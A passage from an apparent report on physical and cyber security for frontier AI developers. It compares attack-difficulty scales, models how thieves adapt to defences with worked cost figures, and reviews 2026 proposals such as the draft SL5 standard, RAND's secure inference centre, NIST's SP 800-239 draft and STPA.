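RAND's OC1 to OC5 levels also describe what an attack requires, and both scales run from what an ordinary person can do to what only a state can. Sandia compares its level 2 to ordinary criminal activity and its level 3 to organised crime, which match RAND's OC2 and OC3 fairly well. The scales differ more at the top. Sandia's level 4 is the capability of a large corporation, and level 5 covers anything that needs state support, while RAND divides state operations into routine ones at OC4 and top-priority ones at OC5. An AI developer worried mainly about states would need RAND's finer division, since Sandia's scale would put most of the developer's hardest cases at level 5. Sandia's highest level for outsiders starts at 40 people, while RAND's OC5 operation has 1,000.

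Sandia's separate factors are more useful for assessing insiders, whom RAND puts in the same class as crime syndicates. For example, a theft by an engineer who copies the weights alone might rate a 3 for the number of insiders, a 4 each for insider access and insider commitment, a 2 each for stealth and situational understanding, and a 1 for each of the other eight factors, for a total of 77. If the developer then requires a second employee to approve every large transfer, the engineer needs an accomplice. This raises the rating for the number of insiders to 5 and nearly doubles the total to 149. Better malware detection would not affect any of the factors that make this theft difficult.

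The result depends on whether Sandia's levels suit an AI company. Sandia puts two colluding insiders on the same level as 40 armed attackers. That may be reasonable at a nuclear site that vets its staff strictly, but two friends on the same engineering team at an AI company might find it much easier to conspire.

### Where the ranking can go wrong

The levels are ordinal, meaning they put attacks in order without fixing the distance between them, so the ranking can depend on the rule used to add them. In the reactor study, a core-melt attack by several insiders working together scored 146 to 150, and one by a highly trained outside team scored 107 to 131. Those scores make the insider attack look clearly harder, but applying the vector rule to the same ratings gives 6.2 to 6.4 for the insiders and 6.2 to 6.9 for the outside team, which makes the outside attack look at least as hard.

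Dividing consequence by difficulty to get a single priority score has the same problem. In the AI example, insider theft gets 5 ÷ 3 = 1.7 and poisoning gets 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so insider theft comes first. If difficulty instead triples with each level, insider theft gets 5 ÷ 9 = 0.6 and poisoning gets 3 ÷ 3 = 1, and the order reverses. A safer method ranks one attack above another only when it is at least as easy and at least as harmful. Those rankings hold whatever numbers the levels stand for, as long as the overall ratings are in the right order.

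Sandia researchers differ in how much they rely on the distances between difficulty scores. Wyss, Clem and colleagues (2010) say in *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis for security assessment problems* that their difficulty measure works with traditional cost-benefit optimisation, which requires those distances to be meaningful. Cipiti and colleagues are more careful, saying only that the levels are "generally thought to vary by powers of 3". They advise readers to take the total lightly and look at the full table of ratings, which is what a developer should do.

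Experts will also disagree about the ratings. Cipiti and colleagues report that their written descriptions of each level kept disagreements to a single level, usually with only a minor effect on the total, and that the results were repeatable. However, about six colleagues from one laboratory discussed the ratings together, which is a weak test of whether another group would reach the same ones. A single level can also matter a lot, since moving one factor from 4 to 5 adds 54 points, more than the data theft's entire score. In the AI example, rating insider theft at 2 instead of 3 would tie it with network theft as the first priority. Analysts can record a range for each disputed rating and check whether the first priority changes.

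A more serious problem is an easy attack that nobody has listed. If a contractor has an unprotected backup of the weights, stealing it might rate a difficulty of 1 and a consequence of 5, and securing the developer's own network would not make that theft any harder. Durán and colleagues recommend several ways to find missing attacks. Analysts can work backwards from a harm, as with a master logic diagram, or forwards from a single failure to what an attacker could do with it. They can also bring in independent specialists to think like attackers, because a system's designers tend to be bad at seeing how others could misuse it. These methods can't prove that the list is complete.

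Durán and colleagues have a better reply for some kinds of attack, which is that reducing the consequences can protect against many attacks at once, including undiscovered ones. For example, offline checkpoints help whether the attacker wipes a training run with malware, a bribed administrator or a bomb, though they do nothing against theft.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to likelihood when attackers want different things. Wyss and colleagues rely on the prediction that, among attacks with similar consequences, the easier ones are more likely. Wyss's discussion of the Oklahoma City bombing shows why the consequences must be similar. If the bombers had wanted only to destroy the building, burning it down would have been easier. If they wanted to kill many people, shooting into a crowd would also have been easier, but fewer people would have died. An analyst has to know what attackers value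 before predicting that they will choose the easier attack.

Sandia draws a separate chart for each type of consequence and looks for the most attractive attacks on all of them. This would help an AI developer because a physical strike might rank below insider theft on a chart of money lost, but could be the worst attack on a chart of months of delay.

Even with separate charts, the developer still has to judge which attackers exist. A difficulty of 4 may deter a criminal group, but it would do little to deter a state that already has drones and is at war, as Iran was when it attacked Amazon's data centres. Durán and colleagues allow for this by letting intelligence override the ranking, so managers may strengthen a site that faces credible threats even though other sites are easier to attack.

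## How attackers adapt and how the analysis can allow for it

In the worked example, limiting outgoing data saved $2.4 billion per attempted theft, but only if thieves kept using the network after the developer made it harder to steal through. The RIMES ratings are a reason to doubt this, because a thief who finds the network too difficult can bribe an employee instead. An adaptive attacker observes the defence and chooses target, method and timing in response, so a security measure can be worth much less, or more, than it seems.

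### Four responses to a stronger defence

A thief who finds the network better protected can try to get the same weights another way, such as through a dishonest engineer. The developer still faces an attempted theft, but with a different chance of success.

The thief can also switch to another target. Suppose a competitor has an equally capable model that a thief could steal with probability 0.45. If the first developer cuts its own probability of theft from 0.52 to 0.28, a thief who doesn't care whose model it is will target the competitor instead. This protects the first developer, but the thief's chance of getting a frontier model falls only from 0.52 to 0.45. Analysts call both kinds of switching threat shifting.

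A third response is to wait for a better moment or try again after a failure. Finally, the thief can give up, which is called deterrence.

*In the Opponent's Shoes*, by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, reviews research on how terrorists make decisions. Terrorists have changed targets quickly when security tightened at their first choice, and they use riskier tactics only when those are more effective. But they do not always choose the target that would best serve their aims, and Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller conclude that they are neither fully rational nor irrational. These findings are fairly good evidence that attackers respond to defences, but weaker evidence that they find the best response. Intelligence services and criminals may make decisions quite differently from terrorists.

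### Choosing a defence by predicting the response

The method that Cox preferred to the product formula, two-level optimisation, selects the defence against which the attacker's best response does the least harm. If P(a, d) is the chance that attack a succeeds against defence d, and C(a) is the loss it causes, the conditional risk of a defence is

R(d) = the largest value of P(a, d) × C(a) over all attacks a

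The developer chooses the d with the lowest R(d) that it can afford. It does not have to estimate how often anyone attacks.

In the example, network theft succeeds with probability 0.52 and insider theft with probability 0.40, and either costs $10 billion. The limit on outgoing data cuts the probability of successful network theft to 0.28. Requiring a colleague's approval for every bulk copy cuts the probability of successful insider theft to 0.25.

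| Defence | Network theft | Insider theft | Thief's best path | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.52 | 0.40 | Network | $5.2 billion |
| Limit on outgoing data | 0.28 | 0.40 | Insider | $4.0 billion |
| Colleague's approval | 0.52 | 0.25 | Network | $5.2 billion |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.25 | Network | $2.8 billion |

The limit on outgoing data now saves $1.2 billion per attempt instead of $2.4 billion. Because the limit costs $120 million a year, its break-even attack frequency doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 attempts a year, or one attempt every ten years.

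The approval rule saves nothing by itself, because the thief prefers the network anyway, but it saves $1.2 billion per attempt once the limit is in place. If the rule costs $60 million a year, the two measures together cost $180 million a year, save $2.4 billion per attempt, and break even at 0.075 attempts a year, or about one every 13 years. A developer that expects an attempt every 12 years should therefore adopt both. A finance committee that considers each proposal separately could easily reject both, because neither is worth its cost alone.

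Cutting the insider's chance of success further, from 0.25 to 0.10, would not lower the conditional risk, because an attacker could still use the network, where the chance is 0.28. Durán and colleagues point out that if attackers know and exploit the weakest scenario, a measure helps only as far as it raises the lowest P_E of any scenario.

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) applies this kind of model to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the Border Patrol at Yuma, Arizona, and an electricity transmission system. Some of its models have a third level, in which the defender acts again after the attack. An AI developer would need that third level to model sabotage, because the worst attack on a training run is the one that leaves the greatest loss after the developer has recovered as well as it can.

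### Judging a defence by the best remaining path

The table suggests that a developer should judge a defence by the best path it leaves the attacker, and recalculate after each change. Recalculating matters partly because figures that made no difference before can become decisive. Brown and Cox observe that information has no value if it cannot change a decision. While the network is the best route, it makes no difference to a thief whether bribery would work 30% or 50% of the time. But the figure matters once the developer considers limiting outgoing data, because the limit is worth $2.2 billion per attempt if bribery works 30% of the time and only $0.2 billion if it works 50% of the time.

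The rule can be too pessimistic, because not every thief can use every path. A hacking group on another continent may have no way to recruit an employee. If half of the thieves could switch to bribery and the other half had to keep using the network, the average chance of success after the limit would be 0.34. The limit would then save $1.8 billion per attempt and break even if there were about one attempt every 15 years.

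It can also be too optimistic. A thief who can check whether the network route will work, and turns to bribery only if it won't, succeeds if either path is open. If the paths are independent, the chance of success is 1 − 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.57 even with the limit, well above the 0.40 of the best single path. Against this thief, the approval rule is useful even without the limit, because it makes bribery, the fallback, less likely to work.

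Both calculations assume that the developer has listed every path.

### When an attack no longer pays

To estimate deterrence, an analyst also needs to know what the attacker stands to gain and lose. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, calculate the attacker's expected gain as

U = P × G − (1 − P) × L − K

P is the chance of success as the attacker perceives it, G is the gain from success, L is the loss from failure, and K is the cost of the attempt. (McGill and colleagues write C for the cost, but here C stands for consequence.) A rational attacker goes ahead only if U is positive.

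Suppose a thief values the weights at $2 billion, an attempt by either route costs $600 million, and failure adds no further cost. The attack pays if P is above 0.30. The thief expects to gain $440 million at 0.52 and $200 million at 0.40, but to lose $40 million at 0.28. The limit on outgoing data alone therefore only changes the thief's route, while both measures together deter the attack. The developer then saves the whole $5.2 billion it would have expected to lose in each attempt, instead of the $2.4 billion it would save if the thief still attacked.

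Deterrence holds here by only a small margin. A thief who valued the weights at $2.2 billion would still attack, as would one whose AI tools had cut the cost of an attempt to $500 million. To deter a state that valued the weights at $10 billion, P would have to fall below 0.06. A developer that relies on deterrence therefore depends on the attacker's valuation and costs, which only the attacker knows.

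Raising the cost of failure can also deter theft. If a failed attempt cost the thief $400 million in sanctions, exposed agents and ruined tools, the insider route would no longer pay at 0.40, and the limit on outgoing data would be enough by itself. A developer can help by keeping records good enough to identify who was responsible, but only a government can impose sanctions.

McGill and colleagues note that decoys and fake cameras can deter attackers without changing their real chance of success, because P is the attacker's perception. This makes it hard to decide how much to reveal about genuine defences. If the developer had installed only the limit on outgoing data, it would do better to keep the limit secret, because thieves who didn't know about it would keep using the network and succeed 28% of the time, instead of switching to bribery and succeeding 40% of the time. With both measures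 in place, it would do better to publicise them, because thieves who understood their chances would stay away. Publicity is therefore most useful to a developer that has no weak path left. However, thieves can learn a lot about a secret defence once they are inside the network.

### Trying again, and waiting

A thief who makes three independent attempts, each with a 0.28 chance of success, succeeds at least once with probability

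1 − 0.72³ = 0.63

Repetition does not make a losing attack profitable if every attempt costs the same. A thief who stops after the first success makes 2.24 attempts on average, spending $1.34 billion for an expected gain of $1.25 billion. But much of the $600 million cost of an attempt may go on malware, training and research that the thief can reuse. If the second and third attempts cost only $100 million each, average spending falls to about $720 million and the thief expects a net gain of about $530 million, so a defence that deterred a single attempt no longer deters a series of them.

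The developer can prevent some of this reuse by closing the flaw, replacing credentials and changing its monitoring after each failed attempt it notices. Trying again also helps the thief little if all three attempts depend on the same flaw.

If an attacker will keep trying, the break-even calculation should count campaigns instead of attempts. A campaign of three independent attempts, each with a 0.28 chance of success, has a conditional risk of $6.3 billion, more than a single attempt had before either upgrade. Without the upgrades, though, the campaign would succeed 89% of the time instead of 63%.

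Deterrence can also fail when an attacker is patient, like the one in Brown and Cox's example who waited for a bad week. The thief considered here attempts a theft only if the chance of success is above 0.30. If the developer switches off the limit on outgoing data for one week a year to move files to a new site, the chance of a successful network theft returns to 0.52 for that week, and a thief already inside the network can wait until then. A developer should therefore base its estimate of deterrence on its weakest week of the year.

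### When better security raises the calculated risk

McGill and colleagues give each profitable path a share of the attacks in proportion to its expected gain, rather than assuming that every attacker takes the best path. The share is smaller if attackers may not know about the path. They divide attacks among parts of a site, and among sites, in a similar way. They then multiply the shares by a baseline number of attacks a year, which experts have to supply.

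When this method is applied to the two routes to the weights, 69% of thieves use the network and 31% use insiders before either upgrade, with an average success rate of 0.48. The limit on outgoing data makes the network unprofitable, so all thieves turn to insiders and the average success rate falls to 0.40. This saves about $0.8 billion per attempt, less than under the best-path rule, because some thieves were already bribing insiders.

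McGill and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented chemical plant. Attackers can carry explosives to a storage tank on foot by three routes, drive them in, or deliver them by manned or unmanned aircraft. The vehicle attack almost always succeeds and does by far the most damage.

| Measure | Annual cost | Annual risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $18,899 |
| Better access control near the tank | $1,000 | $19,003 |
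| Better detection at the perimeter, and signs | $2,500 | $19,248 |
| Vehicle barriers | $5,000 | $2,935 |

The first two measures made attackers on foot less likely to succeed, but the calculated risk still rose because some of those attackers switched to vehicles. The barriers cut the calculated risk by 84%.

The increases depend on the number of attacks staying the same. The larger one is less than 2%, so it would disappear if about one attacker in 50 gave up instead of switching. McGill and colleagues acknowledge that a constant baseline is unrealistic, since determined attackers may also switch to a different type of attack. When there is no defensible baseline, they suggest comparing only how attractive each type of attack is relative to the others, which gives a conditional risk instead of an annual one.

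They also claim, wrongly, that the method gives an upper bound on risk if attackers want to cause as much loss as possible and have perfect information. By their figures, an attack on the tank causes an expected loss of about $126 million when attackers spread themselves over the six options. An attacker who knew only about the vehicle route would use it every time and cause an expected loss of $200 million. A developer that wants a cautious figure should use the best-path rule.

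### Counting deterrence as a benefit

Security budgets rarely account for the attacks that a measure deters. A framework from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, splits the benefit of a measure into fewer attacks, a lower chance that an attack succeeds, and smaller consequences. *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence* (John, Dillon and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with invented figures for sniffer dogs at an airport. The dogs do not change the consequences of an attack, so only the first two benefits apply.

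| Case | Chance of bomb attack in a year | Chance of firearm attack in a year | Bombs stopped | Firearms stopped | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dogs | 5% | 5% | 70% | 70% | $44.3 million |
| Only attackers' choices change | 1% | 4% | 70% | 70% | $16.1 million |
| Only detection changes | 5% | 5% | 90% | 80% | $18.8 million |
| Both change | 1% | 4% | 90% | 80% | $8.6 million |

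The dogs save $35.7 million a year. Deterrence alone would save $28.2 million and better detection alone $25.5 million. Adding these two figures would overstate the benefit by half, because the guards cannot catch an attacker who has already been deterred.

John and colleagues are inconsistent about the value of deterrence. Their general definition compares the dogs' value with and without the change in attackers' choices, which gives $10.2 million. This is what deterrence adds to dogs that also find weapons. In their example, however, they report $28.2 million, which is what the dogs would be worth if they deterred attackers but never found anything.

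They also write that the dogs make a firearm attack more likely, although their figures show the chance falling from 5% to 4%. If threat shifting led everyone who gave up on bombs to use a gun instead, the chance of a firearm attack would rise to 9% and the dogs would save $27.7 million instead of $35.7 million.

An AI developer cannot fill in such a table, because it would need the attack probability both with and without the measure. It can still find out how much deterrence could matter. With both security measures in place, suppose a share s of thieves give up and the rest succeed at 0.28. The saving for each attempt that would otherwise have happened is

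$10 billion × (0.52 − 0.28 × (1 − s))

This is $2.4 billion if no attackers give up and $5.2 billion if they all do. The break-even frequency for the $180 million package falls accordingly, from 0.075 a year to 0.035. Assumptions about deterrence therefore change the break-even frequency by a factor of about two at most, much less than the uncertainty about the loss from a theft. A developer can reasonably leave deterrence out of the calculation and treat it as a bonus, unless its estimate of the attack frequency falls between those two values.

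Counting deterrence does not automatically justify more spending. *Partitioning the Expected Value of Countermeasures with an Application to Terrorism* applies the CREATE framework to measures that protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles. Garcia and von Winterfeldt had studied the same threat earlier in *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, accounting for deterrence and for attackers switching weapons or targets. They found the countermeasures so expensive that doing without them was preferable over a large range of assumptions.

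### Wyss's objection to game theory

Predicting an opponent's best response is a form of game theory, which Wyss thinks is poorly suited to security. He calls a security risk method essentially useless if it ignores deterrence and threat shifting, but argues that game theory runs into practical and mathematical problems when there are many adversaries and many targets, and that it is particularly bad for rare attacks with extreme consequences because the uncertainties are so large. A frontier developer has both problems, because it faces criminals, rivals, employees and several states, each with different aims, and the theft it fears most has no track record.

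Cox (2009) gives a partial answer in *Game Theory and Risk Analysis*. When the defender moves first and the attacker sees that move before choosing, analysts can solve the problem without most of the concepts of game theory. The four-row table above, for example, needed only a comparison of probabilities. Wyss and colleagues wrote in 2011 that their ratings of difficulty and consequence could be used in a game-theoretic estimate of which attacks are likely, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears.

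Other researchers have tried to relax the assumptions. Adversarial risk analysis combines game theory with risk analysis and, according to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, does not assume that each side knows what the other knows. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2017) presents a model for patient intruders that allows for disagreement among experts, unknown motives, and doubt about how far an intruder has already got. These methods represent uncertainty more accurately, but they do not reduce it. Wyss's objection remains strong against using a game to calculate how often a rare attack will happen, but is much weaker against using one to compare two defences.

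Brown and Cox's advice to choose the defence with the least bad worst case also works when there are several types of attacker. Suppose a developer can afford the limit on outgoing data, the approval rule, or cheaper versions of both. The cheaper versions together would leave network theft at 0.36 and insider theft at 0.32. Some attackers can use only the network, some are already insiders, and some can use either route.

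- With the limit alone, the worst case is an insider, at 0.40.
- With the approval rule alone, the worst case is a thief on the network, at 0.52.
- With the cheaper versions of both, the worst case is 0.36.

The mixed defence is the safest choice if the developer cannot say which attackers exist. If they were all outsiders, it would be worse than the limit alone (0.36 against 0.28), and a developer who knew this could avoid the difference by using only the limit. Worst cases are harder to compare when attackers want different things, because the developer must then weigh a stolen model against a wrecked training run.

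### Unpredictable checks and free-ranging red teams

Attackers need information to adapt, and a developer can withhold some of it. Durán and colleagues mention that analysts who look only at the attack itself may miss the option of keeping attackers uncertain about facts they need for planning.

Suppose both security measures are in place, leaving a thief a 0.28 chance of success over the network and 0.25 through an insider. The developer also has an investigation team that can watch one route each night, which halves the thief's chance on that route. If the team always watches the network, the thief uses an insider and has a 0.25 chance. If it alternates on a known schedule, the thief waits for a night when it is watching the staff and has a 0.28 chance over the network. If it chooses at random each night, watching the network about 58% of the time, the thief's chance is about 0.20 on either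 route, at no extra cost to the developer. Random assignment loses this advantage if the thief can see the schedule, so the team should draw each night's assignment at the last minute and keep it off shared calendars.

Red teams, the specialists a developer hires to attack it, can discover changes of method that analysts did not think of, but only if they may choose their own route. A contract that limits them to the customer-facing servers does not show the developer where a thief would go next. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* draws on many red-team exercises in which participants collected public data about a real infrastructure system, built a model of defender and attacker, and used it to find the weak points. An AI developer could give its red team a goal, such as getting a dummy weights file out of the company, and let the team choose the method. After fixing whatever the team used,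 the developer should ask the same people to try again. The fix achieved little if they need only two more days, but if they need three more months, it has also closed the easy alternatives, at least those that a red team may legally use.

### Is distillation a substitute for theft?

Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models, which the US government described in September 2026, looks like threat shifting. Known thefts of weights are rare, while distillation is common and gives a competitor part of what a theft would. This could mean that security around the weights has pushed competitors towards an easier route.

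The evidence is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, because distillation would be attractive even if the weights were badly protected. Suppose distillation brings a competitor $800 million in value, costs $100 million, and nearly always works, for an expected gain of about $700 million. With the figures used above, a theft would be worth $440 million at a 0.52 chance of success and would lose money at 0.28. The competitor would choose distillation in both cases, so we could not tell from its choice whether the developer's security made any difference. The companies that distil models may also be different from the organisations that would steal weights, and a state could do both while the public hears only about the distillation.

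Better evidence that attackers substitute between distillation and stealing weights would be a change in one after the defences against the other changed. If attempts to steal the weights fell while distillation was easy and rose after developers blocked it, substitution would be the natural explanation. Nobody has published such data. The distillers switched automatically between access routes, but that shows only that they substitute one way of distilling for another.

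A developer can take account of the question without settling it. It should include distillation in the table of paths, along with the network and the insider, and recalculate when it makes any of them harder. If it blocked distillation completely, a theft at 0.40 would be worth $200 million to the same competitor and would be its best option.

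## Secure designs, standards and rules for AI facilities

RAND's five security levels describe how strong an attacker a developer should be able to withstand. A company about to build a data centre also has to decide how to construct the walls, whom to let inside and how fast data may leave. Several groups published proposals on these questions in 2026. Most assume a fixed level of attacker, as a nuclear design basis threat does, so they can recommend measures without estimating how often attacks will occur.

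### The draft SL5 Standard

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) assumes an attacker in RAND's top class, OC5, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models would earn more through internal research than through sales. It aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and covers unpublished research as well as weights. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this does not commit either company to adopting the standard.

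The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds or changes. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare.

| Area | Main requirements | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks; weights only in enclaves, each at a single site; a physical limit on data leaving an enclave | Closes the ordinary remote route and slows copying |
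| Buildings | US intelligence rules for secure rooms; shielding against stray signals; double-door entrances | Makes break-ins and eavesdropping harder |
| AI chips | Encrypted data paths, signed code only, tamper protection | Keeps the weights unreadable to a thief who controls the server |
| Staff | Five tiers of vetting and monitoring; two people for critical operations on weights | Forces a lone insider to find an accomplice |
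| Supply chain | Tests of components for tampering; screening of all outside data | Makes hidden hardware and poisoned data less likely to get in |

The isolated network has two parts. Training, fine-tuning and anything else that needs direct access to the weights take place inside the enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run. The rest of the network, which can include offices in cities such as San Francisco, is for other research. AI systems can run their own experiments there in confined environments, using code that has not had full human review.

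A thief with an administrator's account might switch off the limits discussed earlier, and the physical limit on outbound data addresses that weakness. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to prevent a theft even if every other measure fails. Transfers above the limit have to go by encrypted drive, so an adaptive attacker would target whoever approves and carries the drives. This makes the two-person rule for operations on weights as important as the limit itself.

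The building rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form an unbroken barrier, and staff may not bring in wireless devices. Guards have to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is in locked containers, and within 5 minutes if it is not. An analyst can use these times to work out whether guards would arrive before an intruder finished.

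Nearly all these measures make an attack harder or less likely to succeed, but the draft does much less to reduce the consequences. Although availability is one of its goals, its list of key interventions includes no spare power supply or reserve site. Keeping each enclave at one site could also make sabotage more damaging. A developer with a single enclave would lose its whole training run if a drone destroyed that site. Besides the draft's measures, it would need offline checkpoints and a search for vital areas.

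### Three open questions and a shortage of suitable chips

Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, or whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state.

They call their five staff tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and say that developers may need government help. The two-person rule makes up for some of the weakness in vetting. Suppose 100 people hold the highest clearance and each has a 1 in 200 chance of being willing to work for a foreign intelligence service. The chance that at least one of them would is 39%, but the chance that at least two would is only 9%. If better vetting halved the individual chance, these figures would fall to 22% and under 3%. Better vetting therefore reduces the risk by a larger proportion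 when a theft requires two people. The calculation assumes that employees are independent, but a spy who recommends a friend for a job makes the second recruit much more likely.

For outside data, the draft requires a physically separate staging area, automatic screening, and human review of at least a sample of what the screening flags. Because reviewers see only flagged documents, they cannot catch poisoned ones that the screening misses. If screening catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through could plant 2,500. The 2,250 caught might alert the reviewers, but a sophisticated attacker could copy the filter and write documents that pass it. Thiergart and colleagues consider today's best detection insufficient against such attackers and require developers to invest in research on it. This requirement does not protect training runs that start before the research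 succeeds.

Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Even this might not stop a state attacker. If it would not, training across several sites would depend on carrying data between them on drives. The offices in San Francisco also rely on long-distance links, so inadequate encryption could affect where researchers work too.

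The chips may not be ready either. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor. Commercial manufacturers also generally leave physical attacks out of their threat models, and existing chips cannot stop an attacker from combining several authorised operations to extract data. Ascend-CC, a research design, does not rely on trusting the main processor, and it checks the sequence of tasks. Alternatively, a developer could restrict its chips to larger blocks of code already verified as safe in combination, which would complicate the software but not require new chips.

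### RAND's inference centre and two nearer targets

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility that runs finished models but does not train new ones, and is meant to withstand the same class of attacker. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A channel that brings requests in therefore cannot carry weights out, though the system still needs a way to send answers out. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical parts behave as specified.

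Proofs are practical only for simple components, so the design includes as little as possible. RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It believes developers could build them today with proven technologies. This is plausible for the individual parts, but RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim is still untested for a whole facility.

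These limits would make the centre a poor choice for a public chatbot or a research team that changes its software every day. It might suit a government that wants to run a dangerous model for a few hundred officials.

SL3, which aims to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, is a much nearer target. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), RAND's SL3 refers to NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent, which sets requirements for organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claimed that no company met SL3 in July 2025, which fits Thiergart's informal estimate from two months earlier.

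A developer could adopt SP 800-171 and still leave large gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of a single-company training site and finds that none was written for such a site. Most data in a training cluster moves between chips, so little of it passes through a firewall at the entrance, and the fast networks that link the chips have no points where a defender could inspect it. An intruder could also spread across the cluster through the servers' small management controllers. The standards have no category for checkpoints. The foundation recommends overlays on existing standards, the approach Thiergart and colleagues chose.

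The US standards agency, NIST, published an initial draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239) in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST already has guidance. They divide a site into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and discuss threats such as model theft, poisoned data and denial of service. They also suggest limiting how fast data can pass through the gateways of some high-security sites.

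| Proposal | Attacker assumed | Main effect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | Greater difficulty, lower chance of success | Measures that a developer could add quickly |
| RAND's inference centre | The most advanced states | Fewer possible attack paths | Training |
| RAND's SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Lower chance of success | Sabotage, and most operations by states |
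| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | None in particular; it analyses types of threat | Lower chance of success against the computing systems | Buildings, power, cooling, supply chain and staff |

NIST plans to cover the missing parts in separate work. Until it does, the draft gives developers no guidance on the power equipment, which was a target set by itself in the earlier sabotage example.

SL3 also lacks a precise specification. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that the field still has to specify what SL3 to SL5 concretely require and how a company can verify compliance. They want requirements that an auditor can measure, such as how quickly monitoring detects a theft and how often it raises a false alarm. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations.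 Still, the gap they describe is real, because RAND words its levels loosely.

### Starting from unacceptable losses

An analyst using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) reverses the usual order of a security study by starting with the losses that the owner refuses to accept and then asking how the system could let them happen. The analyst does not need to know the probability of an attack or list the possible attackers. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA for accidents in complex systems, and later work extended it to deliberate attacks.

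The analyst takes four steps:

1. Name the losses and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, and the actions by which each controls something else.
3. Ask how each action could become unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause that and set a constraint to prevent it.

A manager who approves the removal of a drive from a weight enclave could let someone outside the company obtain a working copy of the model. The approval is unsafe if the manager gives it for the wrong drive, gives it before a second person has checked the contents, or leaves it in force long enough for another drive to go out on the same form. Refusing approval can also be unsafe, because a second site may need the checkpoint to recover from sabotage. The developer could make each approval valid for one numbered drive and one hour, with a separate procedure for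 emergencies. This would help whether a spy, a careless engineer or an AI agent misused the form.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, report on the use of STPA to protect an AI data centre against a state. They listed the steps the centre had to perform, removed every step and feature it could do without, and then defined how each remaining controller had to behave. They settled on

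- intermittent service that tolerates delays, instead of constant availability,
- fixed software and no networking,
- custom, special-purpose equipment,
- restricted physical deliveries, and
- as few people on site as possible.

These choices resemble the limits RAND accepts in its inference centre, and Comer works at RAND, so the exercise probably influenced the centre's design. The choices lower the chance of a successful attack mainly by removing functions an attacker would use. Comer and Young found that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre had limited potential.

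The reported benefits are encouraging but thinly documented. Comer and Young suggest that executives could settle strategy in two days instead of two months, and they quote favourable comments from executives. The natural test would be to have a second team tackle the same problem by another method, but they do not describe one. They also found that the work needed subject experts throughout, and a facilitator whenever it departed from the standard process. STPA doesn't rank the dangers it finds, so a developer that cannot implement every constraint still needs difficulty ratings or conditional risk to choose among them.

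### Deciding before the threat is clear

A developer can change a password policy in a day, but changing the foundations of a data centre takes much longer. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), focuses on the security that depends on how companies plan, build and run their sites. Changing chips takes even longer. Thiergart and colleagues note that hardware security features take years to develop, and that a customer who misses the design phase cannot influence the chip afterwards.

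Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Developers would implement the slowest measures now and add the restrictions that hinder daily work only when needed. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with a similar purpose, covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, with support across all four. The Institute for Progress recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies agree with NIST's AI centre on guidelines for protecting weights, and test them in a government facility.

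The value of preparing early can be worked out without an attack frequency. Suppose that building a new site to SL5 rules adds $200 million to its cost, while rebuilding it later would cost $1 billion and close it for 60 days, at $5 million a day. Early construction saves $1.3 billion if the developer later needs SL5 and wastes $200 million if it doesn't. It pays if the chance of needing SL5 exceeds

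$200 million ÷ $1.3 billion ≈ 15%

That chance depends largely on how soon the company's own models can automate AI research, and the company can judge this better than it can judge a foreign intelligence service's plans. The calculation also leaves out the months when the developer would have a dangerous model and an unprotected site.

The main risk of preparing early is building the wrong thing. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise their draft significantly and have not settled which parts of ICD 705 should apply. They say the choice depends on whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and stolen research. A sensible developer would start with features that help in either case and are expensive to add later, such as space between duplicate power equipment, solid walls around the computing halls and room for guarded entrances.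 It could postpone items that depend on an unsettled specification, such as fully shielded racks.

### The cost to researchers

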